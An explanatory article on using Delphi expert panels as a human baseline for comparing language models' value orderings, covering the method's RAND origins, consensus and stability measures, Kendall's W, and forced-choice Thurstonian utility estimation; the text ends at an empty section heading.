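# Using Delphi expert panels as a human baseline for AI value judgements

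## What is a Delphi panel, and why compare an AI's values with one?

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show the panellists a summary of the group's answers, and each panellist may then revise their own. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the method in the 1950s and 1960s to make forecasts, and medical bodies now use it to write guidelines. A few researchers have recently used a panel's answers as a human baseline for how a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, ranks values.

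A classroom example shows why people would want such a baseline. A pupil working with an AI tutor fails the same fractions exercise for the third time and types that he is stupid and wants to stop. The tutor can comfort him itself or send him to his teacher. The tutor can respond immediately, but the teacher knows him, and sympathy from a machine may strike him as fake. Unlike the exercise, this choice has no answer key. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) put much the same choice to a panel of experts on education and technology. Of the 17 who answered, one wanted the tutor to give the support itself, eight wanted it to recognise the stress and refer the pupil to a person, and eight said that both have their place, depending on the situation. The tutor cannot wait for the experts to agree, because ignoring the pupil's frustration is itself a decision not to comfort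 him.

Researchers can work out a model's value ordering, a list of values from most to least important, by giving it many pairs of options and recording its choices. (The term describes a pattern in the choices and implies nothing about an inner life.) Autenrieth did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and found a highly consistent pattern. But consistency is not evidence that the ordering is good. An AI tutor that always put obedience above curiosity would produce an equally consistent list, and a school couldn't tell from that list whether to buy the tutor. To judge whether a model ranks comfort too high or too low, researchers need a second list for comparison, and that list has to come from people.

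How the researcher gets the human baseline matters. If she uses her own opinions, the comparison measures how far the model resembles her. A poll of the general public includes many people who have never taught a child. A committee of experienced teachers seems better, but committees have faults of their own. The inventors of Delphi wanted expert judgement without those faults.

### Origins at RAND

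*How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the Delphi method to the early 1950s, when logicians and mathematicians at RAND ran experiments on how well groups of experts predict. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer then made the method different from a plain survey by questioning the same people repeatedly and telling them between rounds how the group had answered.

For their first study, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount, and sent them five questionnaires about a week apart. The first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 and the last from 167 to 360, according to Heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Brown (1968), writing at RAND in *Delphi Process*, says the estimates narrowed from a ratio of roughly 100 to 1 down to 3 to 1, which is a little less than Heise's figures imply. Nobody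 ever learned the correct number. RAND released the results only about ten years later, in Dalkey and Helmer's (1963) *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, which gives the aim as "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

Brown explains the procedure using the question of how many people will live on earth in the year 2000. In the first round, each panellist writes down an estimate. The organisers send back the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked, and the interquartile range (IQR), which covers the middle half of the answers. In the second round, the panellists reconsider their estimates and give reasons. Those with low estimates point to birth control and growing prosperity, while those with high estimates point to medical advances that would lower the death rate. The third questionnaire summarises these reasons and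 invites criticism of them. The fourth adds the counter-arguments and asks for final estimates, whose median becomes the group's answer.

The organisers report both the median and the IQR because the median alone can make a panel look far more settled than it was. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes RAND's first large forecasting study, in which a panel estimated the year by which reliable weather forecasts would have an even chance of existing. The median was 1975, but a quarter of the panel expected them before 1972 and another quarter later than 1988, so the IQR was 16 years.

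### What each feature guards against

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) described three problems with face-to-face discussion among experts. The person who talks most sways the group, even though how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation, which Dalkey called "noise", serves the interests of the members or the group and doesn't help solve the problem. People also shift their opinions towards the majority view. Brown adds that people are reluctant to abandon an opinion they have stated in public.

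Anonymity limits the influence of dominant talkers, because a professor's answer on a questionnaire looks the same as a newcomer's. In some of the RAND experiments, participants also sat in separate cubicles. Repeated rounds reduce stubbornness by letting panellists change their minds privately, which they may do after reading a reason that had not occurred to them.

Instead of discussing the question openly, each panellist sees a summary before answering again. This controlled feedback keeps out most of the noise. The statistical summary at the end guards against conformity. The organisers calculate the group's answer from everyone's final answers, including any dissenter's, so a Delphi panel doesn't have to win over its last dissenter as a committee does before announcing a common view. Dalkey stressed that opinions may still differ widely when the exercise ends.

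The Delphi method only partly protects against conformity. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which the organisers invite anyone whose answer falls outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it. Panellists inside the range don't have to defend their answers, so it is easier to move towards the middle, and some of a panel's agreement may come from people who moved for that reason. The pressure to conform also depends heavily on what the organisers show the panellists. In a recent survey of 272 experts on the dangers of AI, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), panellists saw charts of all the answers and the other experts' anonymous comments, so a member with an unusual view could at least see whether anyone shared it.

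### From forecasts to values

A forecast can be checked against what happens. Gordon and Helmer's panels, 82 people in all, expected a world population of 5.1 billion in 2000 and a permanent moon base by 1984. There was no such base in 1984, so the second forecast was wrong.

Dalkey did not want to wait to see whether forecasts came true, so he gave students almanac questions whose answers he already knew, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. In one experiment, the groups that worked by questionnaire came closer to the truth on 13 of 20 questions, and the groups that talked face to face came closer on the other 7. That difference is too small to prove anything alone, though other experiments also tended to favor questionnaires. It matters more for using Delphi as a baseline that groups whose answers spread more widely had larger average errors. On factual questions, then, agreement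 within a group is some evidence that the group is near the truth.

It is still weak evidence. Brown reports an earlier RAND experiment, also with almanac questions, in which one group received feedback and a control group did not. Feedback brought the answers closer together, but after two rounds the group's estimates were no more accurate than the control group's. The experimenters knew this only because they could check the estimates against an almanac.

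Delphi studies included questions of value from early on, though the answers to such questions can't be looked up. Gordon and Helmer's panel on automation considered ten remedies for unemployment and judged how effective, desirable and probable each one was. It rated the creation of new kinds of employment as highly desirable, and gave a negative rating to laws that would protect household and service jobs from automation. Later events could test the panel's judgements of probability, but not its judgements of what was desirable. Two years afterwards, a project at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), applied the method to education, asking panellists to divide an imaginary ten billion dollars among nearly a hundred proposed reforms of American schooling. Brown writes that the panellists found the choices hard, even though they knew the field and made decisions for a living.

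Dalkey wrote that most people thought there was "no clear sense" in which a value judgement could be true or accurate. Yet he doubted that executives who had just drawn up their company's goals would accept that any other list was as good, so he reasoned that they must in some sense believe theirs is correct. If there is something for a panel to get right, he expected its answers to cluster rather than scatter as they would if chosen on a whim, and not to pile up at both ends of the scale. The answers should also move closer together after feedback, and two similar panels should reach similar answers.

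Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, looked for these signs in two groups of UCLA students, who listed and rated the things they valued in higher education and in life generally. The ratings mostly clustered around a single peak, the two groups' results were highly correlated, and opinions converged about as much as they do on factual questions. Dalkey and Rourke concluded that Delphi suits value questions as well as factual ones.

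Dalkey's experiment supports the claim that the procedure gives orderly and repeatable answers, but not much more. Its two groups were students on one campus in one year, and they would share many views that students elsewhere, or their own grandparents, might reject. A shared prejudice would pass Dalkey's tests as easily as a shared insight. Dalkey also noted some evidence that feedback changes people's answers very little when they are saying how they personally feel. The convergence may therefore depend on whether panellists think they are estimating something or stating their own position.

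Sackman, a colleague at RAND, rejected the method even for forecasts. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" and wanted to replace it with properly tested questionnaires. Defenders of Delphi forecasts could at least answer him by counting how many proved right or wrong, but people who use Delphi to rank values can't check their results this way.

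### A reference standard is not the truth

A Delphi panel can supply a reference standard, the agreed yardstick in a comparison. Researchers often need one where no direct measurement exists. For *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), senior software engineers spent three Delphi rounds ranking pieces of code by how easy they were to understand, and the researchers used the ranking as their "approximation of ground truth". That phrase implies that there is a truth to approximate. This is plausible for code, since some programs do take more effort to understand than others. But philosophers have long disputed whether there is a fact about how a tutor should treat an unhappy pupil, and a Delphi panel can't settle that dispute.

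A more modest reading, which avoids the dispute, is that the panel's value ordering records what these experts thought important when they answered these questions, after seeing one another's answers. A model whose ordering matches the panel's resembles the experts, and may share their mistakes. A panel of headmasters in 1900 might well have ranked caning near the top of its list, and a model that gave the same ordering would have matched the baseline perfectly. Likewise, a model that disagrees with the panel is not necessarily wrong.

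The comparison is still worth making for two reasons. First, many value judgements depend partly on facts. For example, experienced teachers probably know more than most people about whether pupils who get comfort from a machine stop going to their teachers, and their ratings will reflect that knowledge. Second, a published panel is easier to challenge than a researcher's private sense of good values, because critics can see who sat on the panel and what the organisers asked.

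### Ratings, rankings and contested items

Panellists can express what they value by rating items or ranking them. In a rating, they score each item separately; Autenrieth's panel used a scale from 1, "not at all important", to 9, "absolutely important". This lets a panellist call everything important without having to choose between comfort and independence. Ranking forces that choice because panellists must put the items in order, but the order doesn't show how much more they value one item than the next.

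The organisers also need a consensus criterion, which is a numerical rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the panel agrees on an item. These rules differ a good deal, so the same set of answers can pass one and fail another. Autenrieth required an interquartile range of no more than 1 and a rating of 8 or 9 from at least 70% of the panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* required, for some of its questions on a five-point scale, at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it.

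An item that fails is called contested, even if the experts agree about it completely. Under Autenrieth's rule, an item that every expert rated 5 would be contested, because nobody had rated it 8 or 9. An exercise can also succeed when it produces contested items, and one branch of the method, the Policy Delphi, deliberately looks for disagreement. For example, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) questioned 29 European experts on how to govern AI, using a first round designed to bring out the issues that divided them most.

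## How do repeated rounds turn expert opinions into one ordering?

The organisers choose the panellists and collect the values with an open question. The panel then rates or ranks those values in repeated rounds until a stopping rule is met, and the organisers combine the final answers into one list. Choices at each step can change the order, so two careful teams could question the same experts and publish different baselines.

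### Choosing the panellists and the items

Okoli and Pawlowski (2004), in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool*, call the choice of experts "perhaps the most important yet most neglected aspect" of the method. They illustrate a careful procedure with a planned study of online commerce in sub-Saharan Africa. The organisers list relevant professions, organisations and publications on a worksheet before filling in any names, then ask those people to nominate others. Starting from categories makes it harder to fill the panel with acquaintances.

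Okoli and Pawlowski planned separate panels for academics, business people, government officials and staff of non-governmental organisations because they expected these groups to see the subject differently. They wanted to compare the groups, but also wanted each panel to reach a reasonable degree of consensus. Organisers can therefore raise a panel's agreement before asking any questions, by inviting people who are likely to think alike.

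*Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection* (Kalaian and Kasim, 2012) describes a typical first round, in which panellists answer a few open-ended questions and the researchers sort the replies into a list of items. In the second round, panellists can still propose additions and deletions. The researchers can instead write the list themselves, which is quicker, but then the panel can't rank a value that the researchers forgot.

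Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, began with an open round that asked 36 patients and clinicians in Quebec for up to five suggestions each about what mattered most in how clinics organise heart care. They merged the replies into 41 items, from quick appointments to staff who listen.

Merging similar answers takes judgement. Suppose one teacher on a panel about AI tutors writes "patience" and another writes "never making a pupil feel slow". The researchers could treat these as one value or list them separately, which would take up an extra place in the ordering and might push everything below down by one. Okoli and Pawlowski suggest asking the panellists to check how the researchers have interpreted and grouped their answers. The researchers can take each answer back to the person who gave it because they know who wrote what, although the panellists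 don't.

### Rating or ranking

Ratings let panellists call everything important, so they often produce a ceiling effect, where nearly every item gets a top score and the scores no longer separate the items. Lists of values are especially prone to this because people who proposed the items themselves will rarely call any of them unimportant.

Ranking avoids the ceiling but hides the size of the gaps between items. *What are the top priorities of patients and clinicians*, the main report on the Quebec panel, warns that treating all gaps as equal can lead to spurious cut-off points. For instance, a "top ten" may leave out an eleventh item that was almost as popular as the tenth.

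Ranking is also harder work, because a full ranking of 20 items requires ordering 190 pairs, and one of 41 items requires ordering 820. Schmidt (1997) developed a statistical method for Delphi studies that use ranking because earlier studies lacked one. Del Grande and Kaczorowski cite his advice to cut the list to 20 items or fewer before ranking.

Del Grande and Kaczorowski tested whether rating and ranking give different results by running an experiment inside their own Delphi study. After the open round, they randomly assigned half of the panellists to rate the items from 1 to 7 and the other half to rank them. The two groups never saw each other's answers. Each group reduced the 41 items to its own shortlist, and both shortlists happened to contain 16 items.

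Both groups had the same six items at the top, with staff who really listen in first place, but the order of the other five differed. Personal information about one's heart health came sixth by rating and second by ranking, while a single medical record shared by all providers came third by rating and sixth by ranking. The seventh item on each list was missing from the other group's shortlist, and the two shortlists had only 11 items in common.

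Del Grande and Kaczorowski used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the two orderings matched, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They got 0.811, which is fairly high, but they could calculate it only for the items that both groups had kept, so it leaves out the largest disagreements. Some of those disagreements may come from the study's design, because panellists in the second round ranked items within nine short thematic lists, and something had to come last even in a list where everything was important.

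Panellists who ranked found the task harder than those who rated. They typically scored its ease at 4 out of 7, compared with 6 in the rating group. In the second round, only 7 of the 15 who ranked gave reasons for their answers, compared with 14 of the 18 who rated. This is a drawback in a Delphi study because much of what panellists can learn from one another comes from those reasons.

Psychologists have compared rating and ranking for longer, mostly in studies of people's values. Del Grande and Kaczorowski's summary of that work reports that the two methods produce similar orderings when averaged over a group. For a single person, both identify the most and least favoured values about equally well, but rating separates the middle ones less clearly. So whichever method a panel uses, the top and bottom of its value ordering deserve more trust than the middle.

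Some teams use both rating and ranking. For *Care priorities for stroke patients developing cognitive difficulties*, British professionals first rated ten options in each of five clinical scenarios. Each option received much the same approval across scenarios, so the researchers asked the panel to rank the ten options in the next round. The ratings show whether the panel approves of an option at all, and the ranking shows which option it would put first.

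*Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* reports a randomised trial which found that Delphi ratings depend on the order of items in the questionnaire. Del Grande and Kaczorowski dealt with this by shuffling the items for each panellist.

### Feedback and revision

Before the last round in Quebec, each panellist saw their own earlier score beside the group's median and IQR, along with a summary of the reasons for and against each item. For *Consensus on Care Competencies for Community Citizens in Japan*, ten experts rated items from 1 to 9 and could then see how many of them had given each score. These counts would show whether a median of 5 came from a panel that all chose 5 or from one evenly split between 2 and 8. Revised answers alone can't show whether panellists changed their scores because they were persuaded or because they didn't want to differ from the group.

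Kalaian and Kasim advise organisers to drop an item from later rounds once the panel has reached consensus on it. This saves time and does little harm if the aim is a set of agreed statements, but it works poorly if the aim is an ordering. For example, if honesty leaves the survey after round 2 and fairness stays until round 4, fairness has been through two more rounds of feedback, and the panellists never reconsidered the two together.

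### Stopping when people agree, or when they stop changing

A Delphi study can end when the panel reaches consensus, when its answers become stable, or after a set number of rounds, according to *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023). People often confuse consensus, which means that panellists' answers are close to one another, with stability, which means that panellists' answers are close to their own answers in the previous round. If half a panel rates obedience 1 and the other half rates it 9, and everyone gives the same rating in the next round, the answers are perfectly stable but there is no consensus.

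For a value baseline, stability is a better reason to stop than consensus. Organisers who wait for consensus will keep sending questionnaires to a divided panel until some members give in or drop out. If they wait for stability instead, they can report a lasting disagreement as a finding. In *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, a review of how researchers have measured agreement since the method's early days, von der Gracht (2012) notes that consensus isn't the technique's aim.

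Stability is easy to misjudge. Kalaian and Kasim illustrate one test with invented ratings of a single item by 11 experts. The mean rises from 2.73 in the first round to 3.55 in the second. A paired t-test, which checks whether an average change is bigger than chance would easily produce, gives a p-value of 0.18. They conclude that the answers have changed little and that researchers can drop the item from the survey.

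But ten of the eleven experts in the example changed their rating, three of them by three points. The test didn't detect this because some ratings went up while others went down. Kalaian and Kasim also suggest comparing the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, across the two rounds. In their example it changes by only about 0.04, which again suggests stopping. They also suggest correlating each expert's first rating with the second. In the same example that correlation is about 0.04, so an expert's first rating barely predicts the second, and by this measure the panel hasn't settled at all. Kalaian and Kasim recommend using several tests together and advise against t-tests for panels with fewer than 30 experts, and their own example supports both recommendations.

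Real panels can mislead in the same way. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* followed a panel of 12 through three rounds on eight statements. For one statement, the median importance ranking was 4 in every round, but the share of the panel that agreed with it rose from 82% to 100% and then fell to 92%. If the study had ended after the second round, it would have reported unanimous agreement on that statement.

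The same researchers also measured how closely answers matched between rounds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For another statement, the match rose from 0.64 between rounds 1 and 2 to 0.84 between rounds 2 and 3, which suggests that the panel was settling. But the match between rounds 1 and 3 was only 0.43, because small changes had added up. A rule that compares only neighbouring rounds would not detect this larger change.

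Many teams avoid these problems by fixing the number of rounds in advance, often at three. This prevents organisers from stopping when they happen to like the answer, but panellists may still be changing their minds when the last round ends.

### Combining the final answers

Organisers commonly order the values by the panel's median rating. Medians often tie, because most of them fall on the same two or three points of a seven-point or nine-point scale. To handle ties, the stroke researchers ordered the options by median and IQR, then by the share of the panel that approved, and then by the share that approved very strongly. Del Grande and Kaczorowski instead ordered their rated items by the top-two share, which is the proportion of panellists who chose one of the two highest points on the scale.

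These rules can disagree about which value comes first. Suppose five teachers rate curiosity 9, 9, 9, 5 and 5, and all rate patience 8. Curiosity has the higher median (9 against 8), but patience has the higher mean (8 against 7.4) and the higher top-two share (100% against 60%). A model that ranked curiosity above patience would match a baseline built on medians but not one built on means.

After panellists rank the values, researchers usually order them by mean rank. Adding up the ranks gives the same order if every panellist ranked every value. The mean uses every expert's ranking, so one expert with an unusual view can move a value up or down. The median is less affected by that expert but produces more ties.

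Organisers can choose from many measures of how far the panel agrees; von der Gracht's review identified 15 types for consensus or stability. Criteria like Autenrieth's, which set a minimum percentage and a maximum IQR for each item, show whether the panel agrees about an item such as honesty, but not whether it agrees about the whole ordering. Researchers who run ranking Delphis generally use Kendall's W to measure agreement on the whole ordering.

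### Kendall's W, with an example

Kendall's W measures how far several people's rankings agree, from 0 to 1. The formula is:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of experts and n is the number of items. Each item's rank total is the sum of the ranks the experts gave it, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. S is large when the experts agree, because some items get mostly low ranks and others mostly high ones, so their totals are far apart. When the experts disagree, each item gets a mix of high and low ranks, which brings the totals closer together and makes S smaller.

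Suppose five experts rank honesty, autonomy, care and fairness, with 1 as the most important. After the first round, they see one another's rankings and reasons. The fourth and fifth experts then each move care down one place, and the other three keep their rankings.

| | Honesty | Autonomy | Care | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1, both rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2, both rounds | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
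| Expert 3, both rounds | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 4, round 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 4, round 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 5, round 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Expert 5, round 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rank sum, round 1 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Rank sum, round 2 | 7 | 10 | 16 | 17 |

In round 1 the average rank sum is 12.5, and the differences from it are −4.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. S, the sum of their squares, is 45. With m = 5 and n = 4, the formula gives W = 12 × 45 / (25 × 60) = 540 / 1,500 = 0.36. In round 2 the differences are −5.5, −2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, so S rises to 69 and W to 0.55. If all five experts had given identical rankings, S would have been 125 and W would have been 1.

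By a common rule of thumb, a W of 0.5 counts as moderate agreement and 0.7 as strong. Five people who ranked the values at random would score 0.2 on average, so the panel's 0.36 in the first round is weaker agreement than it looks. W can also be converted into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of experts, where −1 means opposite orderings and 1 means identical ones. That average is 0.20 in round 1 and 0.44 in round 2.

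The group's ordering is the same in both rounds: honesty, autonomy, care, fairness. Agreement rose in round 2, but the order of care and fairness became less secure. Care led fairness by three points in round 1 and by only one in round 2. If the first expert swapped those two values in round 2, fairness would overtake care, whereas the same swap in round 1 would have left the group's ordering unchanged. W measures agreement across all the rankings, so it can rise while two values get closer to a tie.

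W can also rise because someone drops out, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose the fifth expert had dropped out after round 1 and the other four had kept their rankings. W would be 0.55, the same as in the real second round, and honesty and autonomy would tie for first place. In the Quebec study, five of the 18 panellists assigned to ranking left before the end, against one of the 18 assigned to rating, although a gap of that size could be chance. Kalaian and Kasim say that researchers typically exclude anyone who misses a round from the final data. A report that gives W for each round should therefore calculate it for the same people each time.

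Many studies add a significance test to check whether the rankings agree more than random ones would. In the example, the test statistic rises from 5.4 in round 1 to 8.3 in round 2. The usual threshold is about 7.8, so the panel seems to pass in round 2. But the test assumes that the experts ranked the values independently, and the fourth and fifth experts revised their rankings after seeing everyone else's. Von der Gracht found Delphi studies with mistakes in their statistical tests or the assumptions behind them. Even a valid pass would show only that the agreement was unlikely to be pure chance, and a baseline requires much more than that.

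### A Delphi ranking as approximate ground truth

The code study from the previous section, *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, followed most of these steps. The researchers approached about 30 software engineers through their own professional networks. Six met the criteria, which included experience with Java and with mentoring junior colleagues, and five took part. The study had no open round to collect items because the researchers had already selected eight short pieces of Java code, all of similar length, from public projects.

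In the first round, each engineer described what each of the eight code snippets did and how hard it was to understand, then ranked them all, with ties allowed. The researchers looked for pairs of snippets that engineers had ranked in opposite orders. In the second round, they showed the panel these disagreements with the reasons on each side, and the engineers ranked the snippets again. The third round was an anonymous online discussion in which the engineers could revise their rankings at any time. The first author moderated the discussion and avoided commenting on the engineers' judgements.

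Over the three rounds, Kendall's W rose from 0.74 to 0.85 and then to 0.93. By the researchers' count, the number of pairs in open conflict, out of 28, fell from 13 to 10 and then to 4. They had planned to stop when all five rankings were identical or after three rounds, and the study ended at the round limit. The answers hadn't stabilised, since more conflicts disappeared in the last round than in the one before. The last round was also the only one with a live discussion, so nobody can tell whether the extra round or the discussion resolved those conflicts.

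The researchers averaged the engineers' five final rankings to get one ordering. The engineers agreed that snippets 1 and 2 were the easiest and that 6 and 8 were among the hardest. The average doesn't show that they split evenly over snippets 4 and 5, in the middle of the ordering. Two engineers thought snippet 4 was easier, two thought snippet 5 was, and the fifth called them equal, so the two snippets have the same mean rank. This pair should count as a conflict under the researchers' definition, and the rankings they published appear to contain five conflicts, not four.

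The researchers then used the ordering to test 14 indirect measures of how hard code is to understand. They took the measures from earlier research and collected them from 44 students who worked on the same eight snippets. The time students took to predict a program's output matched the engineers' ranking well, with a correlation of 0.86. Their accuracy on questions about the code's syntax had a correlation of −0.37, which was, if anything, in the wrong direction. Researchers use the same design to compare an AI with a panel, with a language model's choices in place of the students' results and values in place of code.

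The researchers also checked whether their conclusions depended on how they had combined the rankings. The same measures did well or badly when they tried other aggregation rules and when they replaced the average with each engineer's own ranking. This supports their main result, which rests on the ordering as a whole, but it doesn't settle the order of snippets 4 and 5. A student or model that found snippet 4 easier would agree with two engineers and disagree with two others.

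## How is a model's value ordering measured and compared with the panel's?

A researcher who has a panel's value ordering can measure the model's in two ways. She can give the model the panel's questionnaire and ask it to rate patience or honesty from 1 to 9, as the experts did. This allows a direct comparison, but models' ratings are hard to trust. Alternatively, she can describe two concrete situations, make the model choose one, and work out an ordering from thousands of such choices. The resulting ordering is clearer, although the choices measure something slightly different from what the experts rated.

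### Ratings and forced choices

Models' ratings can show the same ceiling effect as panellists'. An item such as "the tutor should be patient" also makes it obvious which answer people approve of. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, discusses research in which models answered related questionnaire items consistently but everyday queries less consistently. One explanation is that the items' wording let the models recognise the trait and give the socially approved answer.

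*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested how well a model's answers about an abstractly described situation predict its behaviour. The correlation was close to zero (0.04) for direct questions and still weak (0.22) when the models had to choose between two situations.

A forced-choice comparison is a question that makes the model choose one of two options. Autenrieth took the wording from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which used such choices to work out what language models prefer. The prompt describes two scenarios, A and B, and includes an instruction to answer only with the letter of the one the model would prefer.

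Forcing a choice prevents a model from answering that it depends on the situation. Nearly half of Autenrieth's experts thought this about the choice between comfort and referral, but GPT-5.1 had no way to give that answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of whether models' choices match the values they state, tried a version with two extra options, "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide". Researchers disagree about how much the format matters. *GYROval* cites one study in which models' survey answers became closer to random after a correction for the order and labels of the options, and another in which multiple-choice and open-ended questions gave fairly consistent results.

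The question should also make clear what the model gives up by its choice. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) had four models compare 32 attributes of an AI assistant in all 496 possible pairs, using two wordings. In the first, choosing one attribute reduces the other. In the second, it leaves the rest unaffected. Only the first matches the tutor's problem, where time spent on comfort leaves less time for fractions. The paper ranked the attributes by win rate, which is the share of an attribute's comparisons in which the model chose it.

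### From choices to utility scores

Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for each of the panel's 48 principles: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that goes against it. One principle is that pupils should build their own understanding. In the scenario that follows it, the tutor shows several examples and asks what the pupil notices. In the scenario that goes against it, the tutor explains the whole rule before any practice. The 144 scenarios make 10,296 pairs. Autenrieth put each pair to GPT-5.1 ten times, because a model's answers vary between runs at the default settings.

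Each scenario came first in five of the ten runs, because language models often favour an option for its position. If a model always answered "A", this balancing would give each scenario five wins, which looks like indifference, instead of giving one scenario all ten. Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects mostly reflect indifference, since a model with a strong preference will choose the same scenario in either position.

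*When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that averaging results across option orders can hide the fact that a model is ignoring what the options say. The paper had to exclude a DeepSeek model from one comparison because the model kept choosing the option in the same position. A study should therefore report how often the model chose the first option as well as the balanced average.

*Mind the Gap* used settings that remove nearly all randomness, so repeating a question would return the same reply and add no information. It instead used five wordings of each question. These show whether a preference survives a small change in the question, while ten identical runs show only how steady a model is with one wording.

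The ten answers to a pair give a choice proportion, such as 0.7 if the model chose referral over comfort seven times. The Thurstonian model turns these proportions into a utility score for each scenario. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published it in 1927, and Mazeika and colleagues applied it to language models. It assumes that a scenario's appeal varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On each occasion, the scenario that happens to appeal more wins. The probability that x beats y is then:

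P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The top of the fraction is the gap between the two average scores, and the bottom is how much that gap varies between occasions. Φ, the standard normal distribution function, converts the fraction into a probability. An input of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%.

Suppose "refer the pupil to his teacher" has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.6, while "comfort him directly" has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.8. The difference in means is 0.5 and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the model should choose referral with probability Φ(0.5) = 0.69, or in about seven runs out of ten. If both standard deviations were twice as large, the denominator would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.25) = 0.60.

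In practice, the researcher starts with the proportions, and a computer adjusts every μ and σ until the predicted probabilities are as close to them as possible. Mazeika and colleagues ask about only some of the pairs. They start with a random selection in which each option appears equally often, fit the scores, and then ask about pairs whose options have close scores and have appeared in few comparisons so far.

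Only the differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every μ wouldn't change them. A negative score therefore means only that a scenario did badly against the others in the set, not that the model would refuse to act that way. Doubling every μ and σ wouldn't change the predictions either, so a score of 4 in one study isn't necessarily a stronger preference than 2 in another.

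### What consistent choices show

A model's choices are transitive if, whenever it chooses x over y and y over z, it also chooses x over z. If it chooses z over x instead, the choices form a cycle, and no ordering fits all three choices. The pairwise choices among three options can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so random choices would be transitive in 75% of triplets. For GPT-5.1, Autenrieth found 22 cycles in 10,000 randomly drawn triplets, so 99.78% were transitive.

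For a set of scenarios like this one, 75% is too easy a benchmark. A model that always put favourable scenarios above neutral ones and neutral ones above unfavourable ones, but otherwise chose at random, would be 97% transitive. It could produce a cycle only among three scenarios of the same kind, which make up about 11% of all triplets, and a quarter of those would be cycles. GPT-5.1 did better than 97%, but a model could score nearly as high just by telling good teaching from bad. The comparison with the panel depends on the harder task of ordering the good options.

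Researchers also check model fit, the share of comparisons in which the fitted scores correctly predict the winner. Autenrieth reports 92.79%, but 1,018 of the pairs were five-to-five ties with no winner. Predicting every other pair correctly would give a fit of only about 90%, so the calculation must have counted some ties as correct predictions. The fit is still good, which means one list of scores summarises most of the choices.

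Neither check shows that the values are good, or even that the choices are about values. A model that always chose the longer description would make perfectly transitive choices, and the fitted scores would predict them very well.

A model's consistency can also change separately from its preferences. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) measured decisiveness, which is 0 if a model is evenly split on every pair and 100 if it always makes the same choice on each pair. Training Qwen3-14B on documents about an invented reality cut its decisiveness over 500 items from 65 to 33. A researcher who looked only at which item came first could miss a change like that.

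### One ordering or several?

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent choices as noise around a single ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that some inconsistency comes from mixing several orderings. They tested seven language models on jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, city populations and isotope half-lives. The models compared 50 items of each kind in every possible pair, in both orders and with four wordings.

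In the car dilemmas, the model GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Elections can produce such a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a mixture, in which each choice follows one of several orderings drawn at random. In most cases the mixture predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. It helped most with the car dilemmas and the half-lives.

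Half-lives have correct answers, so several orderings of them are a sign of confusion rather than competing values. The same happened with city populations, where DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a true mixture of orderings from noise that affects several comparisons together.

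Their statistical test also assumes something that the Thurstonian formula does not. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, the test assumes that x beats z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. This holds when every item is equally noisy, but an item with an unusually large σ can violate it even if there is only one ordering. A true cycle like the one with the athlete is stronger evidence against a single ordering, because the item with the higher μ always wins more than half the time, so no values of μ and σ can produce a cycle.

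If a model mixes several value orderings, its average ordering can be misleading when compared with a panel's. A model acting as a tutor might put independence first in six conversations out of ten and comfort first in the other four. Its average would match a panel that favours independence, but if each pupil had one conversation, four in ten would get a tutor that put comfort first. Chawla and colleagues found pairs of models whose overall orderings had a high Spearman correlation even though some of the orderings within them disagreed.

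### Changing the question changes the ordering

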